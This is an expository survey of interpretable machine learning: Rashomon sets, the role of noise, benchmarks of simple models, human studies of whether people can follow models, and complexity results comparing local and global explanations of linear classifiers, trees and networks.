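A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model if simple models are spread throughout the class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of all models are good, a sample of 500 simple models has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the chance is about 39%. They admit that simple models are never a random sample in reality. Their more general argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, as a deep tree often has a shallower tree that makes nearly the same predictions. Under that assumption, a Rashomon set large enough to hold many well-separated complex models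 has a simple model near each of them.

Nobody can check the key condition directly, because it concerns errors on all future cases. But if several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. Semenova and colleagues also found that, in all 52 datasets they examined, allowing more complex models, such as deeper trees, first reduced the training error. The error then levelled off while the share of good models in the class began to drop. They suggest choosing the complexity at that turning point.

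### The role of noise

Many outcomes that people want to predict are partly random. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job next spring, which isn't in any court record. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that simple models are competitive because of this randomness.

If a complex model is wrong in 10% of cases and a simple one in 20%, and chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complex model's error rises to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% and the simple model's to 38%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four. Accuracy also becomes harder to measure. On 1,000 test cases, the typical sampling error of the complex model's score rises from about 0.9 to 1.5 points.

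Semenova and colleagues' argument rests on this greater variability. Because results on the training data become a worse guide to new cases, complex models fit more of the noise, and an analyst who tests on held-out data will switch to a simpler class. When they added noise to four real datasets and used held-out data to choose the depth of a tree, the best depth fell as the noise increased. They also confirmed on 19 datasets that a larger share of the models in the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

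A changing world can have a similar effect. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider models trained in one place and used in another, assuming that the linear part of the relationship is the same in both. They prove that a flexible model that has also learned the non-linear part does worse than a linear model if less than half of that part carries over. Suppose the flexible model has learned that prices for a certain kind of flat in one city are 40 thousand above the straight line. If the difference in the next city is 10 thousand, the flexible model is off by 30 thousand and the linear model by 10 thousand. If the difference is 30 thousand, these errors are reversed. Lin and colleagues stress that linear models have no protection when the linear part itself changes.

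These arguments barely apply to problems with a complicated pattern and hardly any noise. Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set can be tiny in such cases. For the same reason, they say, imitating an existing black box usually involves a trade-off, since its outputs are a complicated function without noise. Results in *XNNTab* (2025), which proposes a neural network with more interpretable features, show how much the loss of accuracy from using a simple model varies. On one of its seven datasets, logistic regression had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.701, close to the best black box's 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, against 0.638 for the best black box. On a third, logistic regression scored 0.358, but a decision tree reached 0.932, close to the best black box's 0.974. An analyst who tries only one kind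 of simple model may therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model simple.

### Equally good models with different reasons

If many models are equally accurate, an explanation of one of them may depend on which model somebody happened to pick. Rudin and colleagues measured how much their loan models depended on each feature by scrambling its values and recording how much the error increased.

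| Model | Accuracy | Another agency's risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of available credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Additive model with two layers | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

A borrower who uses most of their available credit would be told that this was a main reason for refusal if the lender used logistic regression, but that it hardly mattered if the lender used the additive model. The explanations may differ partly because the inputs overlap, as with the lasso's choice between two measurements of size. A risk estimate from another agency probably already reflects credit use, so a model can rely on either.

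Near-optimal models also differ in their predictions for individual people. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes the number of such models from how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different features. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that a person's prediction can depend arbitrarily on the training data or the learning procedure.

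Semenova and colleagues found that the good models' predictions tend to differ more as noise increases. In noisy fields like criminal justice and lending, a simple model therefore probably loses little accuracy, but another model of the same quality might have decided a given case differently.

Black boxes have this problem as well, and Rudin and colleagues see having many good models mainly as an opportunity. A doctor with the whole set could reject every tree in which asthma lowers the risk and choose among the rest. Algorithms can now list all good sparse trees for many datasets, and a visual tool lets people browse the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds almost all of the good trees with far less time and memory. Someone who only wants to know how many people get conflicting predictions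 may not need a full list. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small, varied collections of models gave nearly the same answer as a set of roughly 2 million trees.

The freedom to choose among good models has a drawback that Rudin and colleagues don't discuss at length. A lender could pick the model whose reasons are easiest to defend in public. Those reasons would be true of that model but would tell a refused applicant little about whether another good model would have approved the loan.

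### A benchmark of interpretable methods

The largest recent comparison, which Billa and colleagues published in January 2026, covers 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tested nine methods on the numerical datasets and seven on the others. They split each dataset in four ways into training data (50%), validation data for adjusting the settings (25%) and test data (25%). They allowed up to 50 rounds of adjustment and 300 seconds for the final training, and trained models more than 700,000 times.

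Explainable boosting machines, the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, did best on numerical outcomes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and linear models were near the bottom. On yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods had no reliable ranking. This roughly fits the argument about Rashomon sets for classification, but for numerical outcomes the choice of simple form clearly mattered.

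Comparisons within a family of models show more directly what sparsity costs:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso instead of ordinary linear regression | No significant difference | Fewer non-zero weights | Both fast |
| Lasso with powers and products instead of plain lasso | Higher | Many more terms | Much longer |
| Optimal sparse trees instead of ordinary trees | Similar, slightly lower | Far fewer nodes | About 100 times as long |

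Dropping features or nodes that contribute little barely reduced accuracy, though finding the smaller tree took much more computing. Giving up curves and interactions reduced accuracy substantially. Symbolic regression also did worse relative to other methods on larger datasets, and extra training time didn't help. Billa and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use the additional data because it strictly favored short formulas.

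They also left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested the models on it. The lasso held up comparatively well, but the boosting machines, symbolic regression and another additive method still performed best. This is only indirect evidence about Lin and colleagues' result, because that result concerns a change in the relationship between features and outcome.

The main comparison includes no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy people lose by requiring an interpretable model. Billa and colleagues used the number of weights or nodes as a substitute for measuring how well people understood the models.

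### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) makes a much bolder claim than Rudin's group, arguing that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It also claims that its own language models match opaque ones without compromising interpretability.

The paper's theory begins with the opposite result. It requires an interpretable model to base its output on concepts that the user understands, combined in a way the user can follow. The concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the outcome than the input does. Writing I(A; B) for the amount of information that B carries about A, the paper gives

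I(outcome; prediction) ≤ I(outcome; concepts) ≤ I(outcome; input)

An interpretable model loses information whenever its concepts leave out something relevant or the permitted ways of combining them are too simple. No design can avoid this loss as long as the model uses only the concepts.

The proposed solution is to add a second component, called a residual, which can use the entire input:

output = interpretable part + residual

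In the flat example, the interpretable part could be the formula with size and rooms, and the residual could be a correction that a neural network computes from photographs. The paper requires that the residual not influence the training of the interpretable part, so that switching off the residual leaves exactly the formula that training without it would have produced. It also requires that changing a concept have the same effect with the residual as without it, so an extra room should still lower the price by 10 thousand.

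The researchers tested this on small language models that they trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the version designed for both conditions came closest to the ordinary model. When its residual was switched off, its perplexity rose to about that of the concepts-only model.

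So the model regained its accuracy, but with a component that nobody can interpret. One of the paper's premises is that fixing the concepts should fix the output, which holds for the interpretable part but not for the sum of that part and the new component. If the photographs add 60 thousand to a flat's price, the agent knows the size of the correction but not the reason for it.

The new design kept most of the effect that changing a concept had in the model with concepts alone, whereas an unconstrained residual reduced that effect to about a third. With the new design, people who know what a concept does can therefore still rely on that knowledge after the residual is added. But they can't meet the whole-model standard, which requires predicting the model's outputs.

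Another experiment in the paper shows the trade-off. Steerling-8B, a large public language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 human-labelled concepts, but its predictions depend almost entirely on around 500 of them. The researchers regard even 500 as too many for a person to inspect, so they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts for each prediction. This reduced the number of concepts the model depended on to exactly 16 but made its predictions worse.

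## Can people follow small models better?

Billa and colleagues counted weights or nodes, which measures a model's size but not whether people can follow it. To test that, researchers have to turn the levels of interpretability into tasks with right and wrong answers.

Studies mostly use three kinds of task. In a simulation task, a person gets a model and a case and works out the model's output, such as 230 thousand for the flat with 80 square metres and three rooms. In a "what if" task, the person already knows that output and works out what it would be after a change, such as 220 thousand with a fourth room. A component question is about one part of the model, such as whether the predicted price goes up or down with the number of rooms if the size stays the same.

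The tasks match the levels only loosely. Simulating the model on one case tests the less demanding subtype of Lipton's simulatability, which depends on how much work one prediction takes, not on the model's size. "What if" questions are closer to Räz's idea of grasping a function, though they usually cover only a small change to one case. Questions about a component test whether someone can read that part of the model, but Lipton's decomposability also requires the part to have an intuitive explanation.

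### Trees, weighted sums and a small network

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave the first two tasks to 1,000 people on the online platform Prolific. They call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, although they take the first from Lipton's notion of whole-model interpretability.

Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features, which they named with letters so that participants couldn't use outside knowledge. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with steps such as multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The paper describes the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but the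 worksheet in the paper shows two such layers, which require 18 multiplications when there are two features.

In the "what if" task, participants saw a slightly changed case next to their completed worksheet, with no blanks for a new calculation. Every answer was yes or no. Half the correct answers were yes, and half the changes reversed the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results cover the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

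| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models on both tasks. They also did better with logistic regression than with the network on "what if" questions, but the difference in simulation was not significant. They simulated all three models better than chance, but did not do better than chance on "what if" questions about the network.

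Both negative results depend on a statistical correction. Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) by 28, the number of tests they considered. Without this correction, the p-value would be about 0.046 for the difference in simulation and 0.028 for the network's "what if" score, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. People may therefore have a slight ability to answer such questions about a small network. But although most of them could do its arithmetic, this helped them very little in predicting what it would do with a similar case.

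The tree had an advantage on the "what if" task because anyone could follow the diagram again from the top in a few seconds. This probably explains why the two scores for trees are almost identical.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. A tree needs three for each question on the route (looking up the feature, checking whether the route has ended, and comparing) and two more at the end, so a route with five questions takes 17. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Their accuracy fell clearly as the count rose for trees, but the researchers found no clear trend for logistic regression or networks.

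Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. But no participant got a tree or a logistic regression that needed that many, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to the kind of model. The study therefore can't show whether a compact network is easier to follow than a huge tree, as Lipton suggested it could be.

### When weights are easier than rules

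A more recent study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), found that decision trees aren't always the best explanation. In it, 340 people predicted the decisions of two neural networks, each using six features. One network judged the quality of wines and the other judged whether mushrooms were edible. To explain the network, participants were given the weights of a linear model that imitated it, a decision tree that imitated it, or both. Sometimes they also had to change one feature to get a different decision from the network.

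The weights helped most with wine, whose features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, whose features didn't. People were worse at changing a decision than at predicting one. They were also much less accurate when they had to remember the tree than when they could see it, but this was not true of the weights.

The result about memory matters for Lipton's idea of contemplating a whole model at once. Slack and colleagues' participants could always see the tree, so they only had to trace one route through it. Someone who has the whole model in mind should be able to use it from memory, and a few weights may be easier to use that way than a tree.

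In an earlier round of interviews, 24 students explained how they reached their answers. Some multiplied the features by the weights and added up the rough results. Others remembered only which features counted for or against a decision and checked whether those features were high or low. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, this shortcut predicted the model's output better than approximate calculation did when the numbers were large.

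### Two weights or eight, visible or hidden

Even people who can predict a model's output may not use the model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

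In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two weights guessed its predictions best, while those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned to compare eight weights with none, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The eight-feature model should do well on decomposability, since each weight is an amount of money per bathroom, per square foot and so on, but showing all the weights seems to have confused people more than it helped them.

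Seeing a simple model did not make people follow it more closely either. On ordinary flats, estimates were about as far from the predictions of the model with two visible weights as from those of the model with eight hidden ones. People would have been more accurate if they had just copied the model. A third experiment measured how far they moved from their own first guess towards the model's prediction:

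weight of advice = |final estimate − first guess| / |model's prediction − first guess|

Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the most complicated hidden one.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that people who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

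Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes less. The visible numbers may have distracted them from the odd layout. They may also have stuck too close to the high prediction they had just worked out, while the others had written down a lower figure because they wrongly expected the model to allow for the layout. In the third experiment, where people valued every flat before they saw any model, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected mistakes. In the fourth, participants did not have to guess the model's predictions, and those who saw the weights again corrected less. A message pointing out the unusual layout removed most of this difference. For the strangest flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was not significant, but the experiment can't rule out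 a small one.

The researchers themselves found the weights very useful. They designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma mistake in a similar way, by studying a graph rather than checking patients one by one. Visible parts may therefore help someone looking for a model's weaknesses but distract someone valuing a flat. The experiments tested only ordinary members of the public with one linear model, so doctors or estate agents might behave differently.

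### Questions about one part

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, turned both of Lipton's requirements into survey questions about randomly generated formulas. For simulatability, respondents had to choose the right output or graph. One question asked for the value of

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. For decomposability, they had to say how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range and the others stay fixed, for instance whether it ever becomes negative.

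The researchers got 2,672 answers from 334 people. They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4s − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, n is the number of operations, s is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic (such as sines), and c is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. The flat model has four operations and a total of five variables and constants, so it scores 79.1 − 1.8 − 2 = 75.3. Replacing the size with its sine would lower the score to 71.2.

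Each extra feature in a linear model lowers the score by 1.8 points, because it adds a weight, a multiplication and an addition. With 44 features the score would be below zero, which makes no sense for a percentage. The formulas in the survey had at most four variables, so the score isn't reliable for models that large. Even for small formulas, it accounts for only about half of the variation in the answers.

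A more basic problem is that Virgolin and colleagues combined the answers to both kinds of question, assuming they measure interpretability equally well. Their score can't distinguish a formula that is easy to calculate from one whose parts are easy to read. The variables also had no meaning, so the survey could not test whether inputs have an intuitive explanation.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, asked more practical questions about weights. In logistic regression, the weights add up to log odds, and people find it hard to convert these into probabilities. Suppose two borrowers have a 10% and a 25% risk of default, and a feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit for both. This multiplies their odds by five:

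10% risk: odds of 0.111 become 0.556, a risk of 35.7%

25% risk: odds of 0.333 become 1.667, a risk of 62.5%

The same weight adds about 26 percentage points for one borrower and 37.5 for the other. A bank that treats anyone above 50% as high-risk would reclassify only the second.

The researchers propose replacing the conversion with a straight line:

probability = 0.5 + (total score) / 5.2

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The weight of 1.61 then adds 31 percentage points for both borrowers. They compared the two versions, each with two features, in a survey of AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The 36 people whose answers they analysed saw the weights, one input with its output, and a change to one feature. They could usually say whether the output would rise or fall with either version. When they had to choose the approximate size of the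 change, the share of correct answers was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher with the straight line (the 95% confidence interval).

This is a problem for every additive model that predicts probabilities, including the one for pneumonia. If a graph adds one point for a high fever, the fever always raises the total score by one point, but how much it changes a patient's risk depends on what all the other graphs add.

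The survey somewhat overstates the difficulty. Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell participants what kinds of model they were looking at, so even an expert had to infer the logistic curve from a few training examples. A drawback of the straight line is that it turns every risk below about 7% into zero and every risk above about 93% into certainty. On loan data from Lending Club, some of the straightened models predicted exactly 0 or 1 for about 80% of borrowers.

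Interactions are even harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well people read the heat maps that Lou, Caruana and colleagues use for pairs of features. The alternative is to draw several curves for one feature. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. Between 8 and 10 in the morning, the prediction falls by 353 rentals on a working day and rises by 134 on a day off. With heat maps, the change also depends on every other feature that the model pairs with the hour.

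Twenty-five people answered questions about the effect of the hour with both versions. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with a single curve plus heat maps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%, so experience did not help with heat maps. Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Models with separate curves were less accurate than models with pairs on 8 of 14 datasets with a numerical outcome.

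Some questions about a model's components are too easy to show whether people follow one form better than another. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a formula for predicting loan defaults that multiplies powers of 42 features. They cut it to seven features, then rewrote it in simpler forms, including a scorecard that gives up to five points for each condition, such as a low total payment, and a tally that only counts the conditions. They showed 36 people the forms and asked how a stated condition would affect the prediction. For every form, including the formula, between 92% and 100% of the answers were right. Participants found the simpler forms easier, and finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different ones.

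Simplification changed the model much more than these answers suggest. The seven-feature formula scored 0.885 on a measure of how well a model finds the rare defaults, while the scorecard scored 0.329 and guessing scores 0.10. The scorecard also ranked borrowers very differently from the original formula. Someone who understood the scorecard perfectly could therefore still know little about the model it came from.

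### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, many researchers now test explanations on other models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to imitate the model being explained, once with explanations and once without. It treats the gain in accuracy as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people. Other researchers show the explanations to a language model and have it predict the explained model's outputs.

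*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) shows two ways a language model can do well on such a test without help from the explanation. The first is to solve the original task. If a classifier sorts short biographies by profession, a language model can read a dentist's biography and answer "dentist", which will often match the classifier's output.

The researchers chose their test cases so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. A language model that always gave the true answer would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. The language models were given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about how the classifier worked, yet they matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Even if they matched all of its correct answers, they must also have made at least 40% of its mistakes on those datasets,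 since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models in the study. One explanation linked the class "dentist" to words like "professor" and "scholarship", and another linked it to "dentistry" and "teeth". Both got an average score of 0.712 on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations made more difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

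Replacing the class names with Class 0 and Class 1 stops the language model from answering "surgeon", but the model can still succeed if the explanation reveals which class is which. The researchers showed this with a fake explanation that only names the class, so that Class 0 comes with the word "surgeon". It beat all the real explanations, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works.

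A high score on an automated test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. Subtracting the score obtained without explanations deals with the first problem but not the second. The researchers recommend including a fake explanation of this kind in every comparison, using several language models, and choosing more cases where the classifier is wrong. They tested only fairly small language models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might use explanations better, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

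Automated tests have a further limitation for the question of whether small models are easier to follow. Lipton's standard of reasonable time comes from the limits of human attention and memory, and a language model has different limits. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a program that imitates the human ones. It forgets weights it hasn't used recently, takes one second to read a number and two to do a sum, and finds a decision harder when the contributions conflict. It measures this by

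evidence = |sum of the contributions| / (sum of their absolute sizes)

With contributions of +30 and +10, the evidence is 40/40, or 1, but with +30 and −10 it is 20/40, or 0.5. The program matched the participants' answers better than ordinary machine-learning models did. Such a program could help designers compare explanations before they recruit people, though so far it covers only weights and rules for tables with a few features.

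### Passing without understanding

People can also pass these tests without understanding the model. Sixty per cent of Slack and colleagues' participants correctly worked out a neural network's output by following a worksheet. At the end, they had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. Someone who understood this step could skip the calculation, because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more.

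Some of the students Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed changed the network's decision by repeating what had worked on an earlier case. Others always moved the feature in the tree's first question across its threshold, which often works even for someone who has forgotten the rest of the tree.

Knowledge of the subject can also distort the results. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs, counts an answer as correct if it matches the model's decision, whether or not the model is right. A birdwatcher who named every bird correctly would score well if the model made few mistakes, but would miss exactly the cases where the model fails. Artificial features named with letters prevent this, but they also remove everything that could make a part of the model seem right or wrong.

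Failure is just as ambiguous, because someone who understands a linear model perfectly can still multiply incorrectly, and Slack and colleagues would have counted that as a wrong answer.

The tasks also don't test whether people can notice that part of a model is dangerous, the ability that made the pneumonia model useful. The task about the flat with three bathrooms comes closest, but participants judged prices rather than the weight itself. None of these studies gave doctors a risk model with a mistake like the one about asthma and counted how many found it.

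## Is the whole model harder to explain than one prediction?

People's scores on a test of understanding depend partly on who they are and how the researchers word the questions. Complexity theory, which studies how the work a computer needs grows with the size of a problem, offers a measure that depends only on the model and the question. It can also directly compare explaining one prediction with explaining all of them. For some models and one precisely defined kind of explanation, the whole model is easier to explain than one prediction, although Molnar's view that global understanding is usually out of reach might suggest otherwise.

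### Computing time as a measure

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if answering questions about its predictions takes less computation. They imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or which of its features were enough for the rejection. For example, the model might reject any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contained. A third question is how many of the possible papers with certain features the model accepts.

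An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If it takes n³ steps for n features, doubling the number of features makes it take eight times as long. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no features takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra feature doubles the time. At a billion combinations a second, 60 features would take more than 36 years.

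NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can changing at most five features reverse this prediction?" is in NP, because one altered case with a different prediction proves that the answer is yes. coNP is the class of questions for which a "no" has such a proof. "Do these five features settle the prediction, whatever values the others take?" is in coNP, because one counterexample proves that the answer is no. The complete problems of a class are its hardest, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would make every problem in both classes solvable in polynomial time.

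Nobody has proved that no such method exists. That conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still open in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. All the hardness results below depend on it or on similar assumptions. They don't mean that a problem takes exponential time. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard NP-complete problem does.

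Barceló and colleagues compared linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks that take yes-or-no features. Finding the smallest change that reverses a prediction takes polynomial time for linear classifiers and trees but is NP-complete for networks, which fits the common belief that networks are less interpretable. The ranking of linear classifiers and trees, however, depends on the question. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easy for a tree, because one can add up the inputs that reach each "yes" leaf, but for a linear classifier it is as hard as for a network.

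### Reasons that settle a prediction

A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, distinguish a local version from a global one. Write (x_S; z_rest) for a case that has the values of x on the features in S and the values of z on all the others. S is a local sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

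f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

and a global sufficient reason for the model if this holds for every x as well as every z.

For example, a linear classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, might output yes if 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ is at least 3.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Total | Answer | Smallest local sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No | x₁ and x₂, or x₁ and x₃ |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | No | x₁ and x₂ |
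| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | No | x₁ and x₃ |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Yes | x₂ and x₃ |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | Yes | x₁ |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4 | Yes | x₁ |
| 1, 1, 0 | 5 | Yes | x₁ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | Yes | x₁ |

For the input (1, 0, 0), x₁ is a sufficient reason by itself, because it already brings the total to 3. Globally, all three features are necessary. Changing x₁ reverses the answer for (0, 0, 0), changing x₂ reverses it for (0, 0, 1), and changing x₃ reverses it for (0, 1, 0).

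With three features, anyone can find these reasons by going through the table. The table below shows how hard it is to find the smallest reason when there are many features. The local results come from Barceló and colleagues and the global ones from Bassan and colleagues.

| Model | Smallest reason for one prediction | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
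| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Complete for a class above NP and coNP | coNP-complete |

So the whole is harder than the single case for linear classifiers, and easier for trees and networks.

### Why linear classifiers are easy locally and hard globally

A computer can explain one prediction of a linear classifier by first ranking the features by how strongly they support the answer. It then fixes them in that order until the answer stays the same even when the rest take their least favourable values. For (0, 0, 0), fixing x₁ at 0 isn't enough, since the other two could bring the total to 3. Fixing x₂ as well limits the total to 1, so the answer stays no. This method always finds a smallest reason, because each feature adds to the total independently of the others.

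The global question is whether a feature ever changes the answer. In the example, x₃ has a weight of 1, so it can change the answer only if the other features total exactly 2, which happens when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0. If the weight on x₂ is raised from 2 to 3, the other features can total only 0, 3 or 6, so x₃ never changes the answer, although its weight is still 1.

With many features, this becomes the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given set add up to a given total. It is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that the global task is hard.

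The proof relies on weights with many digits. If 1,000 features have whole-number weights from 1 to 10, their total can't exceed 10,000, so a computer can keep a list of the possible totals. For a points score such as CHADS₂, it is therefore easy to find which features can ever change the prediction, however many features there are. Barceló and colleagues prove a similar result for counting the cases that get a yes.

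### Why trees and networks are the other way round

Suppose a decision tree gives the same answers as the first version of the classifier but tests x₂ first. If x₂ is 1, the tree tests x₃, and if that is also 1, the answer is yes. In all other cases, it tests x₁ last, and that value settles the answer. For the input (1, 1, 1), the tree tests only x₂ and x₃. Those two features are a sufficient reason for the answer, but the smallest sufficient reason is x₁ alone, which the tree doesn't test for this input.

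Dropping features from the path an input takes through the tree is therefore not enough to find the smallest set of features that settles the answer. Ranking the features doesn't work either, because how much one feature helps depends on which others are already fixed. A computer can quickly check any one set against the tree's leaves, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

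Finding a set from which no feature can be dropped is much easier. One method starts with all the features, goes through them one at a time, and removes each one if the rest are still sufficient. The result depends on the order. For (1, 1, 1), removing x₁ first leaves x₂ and x₃, while removing x₂ first ends with only x₁.

Bassan and colleagues prove that globally there is only one such set, so the order makes no difference. The set consists of exactly the features that can each reverse some prediction on their own. Every global reason must include all of these features, and they are enough, because changing the remaining features one at a time never changes the prediction.

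A feature can reverse a tree's prediction on its own if the conditions for reaching two leaves with different answers conflict only on that feature. A computer can find every such feature by comparing pairs of leaves. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 523,776 pairs, which take only moments to check.

A single prediction can have a very large number of local reasons. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if at least 10 of its 20 features are 1. When all 20 are 1, any 10 of them are enough to guarantee a yes, and none of those 10 can be dropped, so the prediction has 184,756 such reasons. The only global reason is the set of all 20 features.

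Bassan and colleagues attribute the advantage of the global task to this uniqueness. Uniqueness can only be part of the explanation, because the classifier with 20 features is linear and any ten of them form one of its smallest local reasons, so finding one is trivial. The difficulty of a task depends on both how hard it is to check a set and whether it requires a search among sets. For a linear classifier, the local task needs no search and the global check is hard, whereas for a tree both checks are easy and only the local task needs a search.

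For a neural network, checking even one set of features is coNP-complete, both locally and globally. The local task also requires searching through exponentially many sets, while the global one needs only one check for each feature. Bassan and colleagues suggest using existing verification programs for those checks, though a single check can take a very long time on a large network.

The order reverses again when the question is whether one feature can change a network's prediction. For a given case, one can find out by changing that feature and running the network once more. Deciding whether the feature can change the prediction in every possible case is coNP-complete. Counting the cases that keep their prediction when some features are fixed, however, is equally hard locally and globally for all three kinds of model.

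### Additive models

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, extended the analysis to classifiers that add up one curve per feature and output yes if the total is high enough. If each feature has only a few possible values, such models behave like linear classifiers. A computer can find a smallest local reason in polynomial time by finding the highest and lowest point of each curve and ranking the features by how far each could move the total against the prediction. But deciding whether a feature is redundant, meaning it never affects an output, is coNP-complete.

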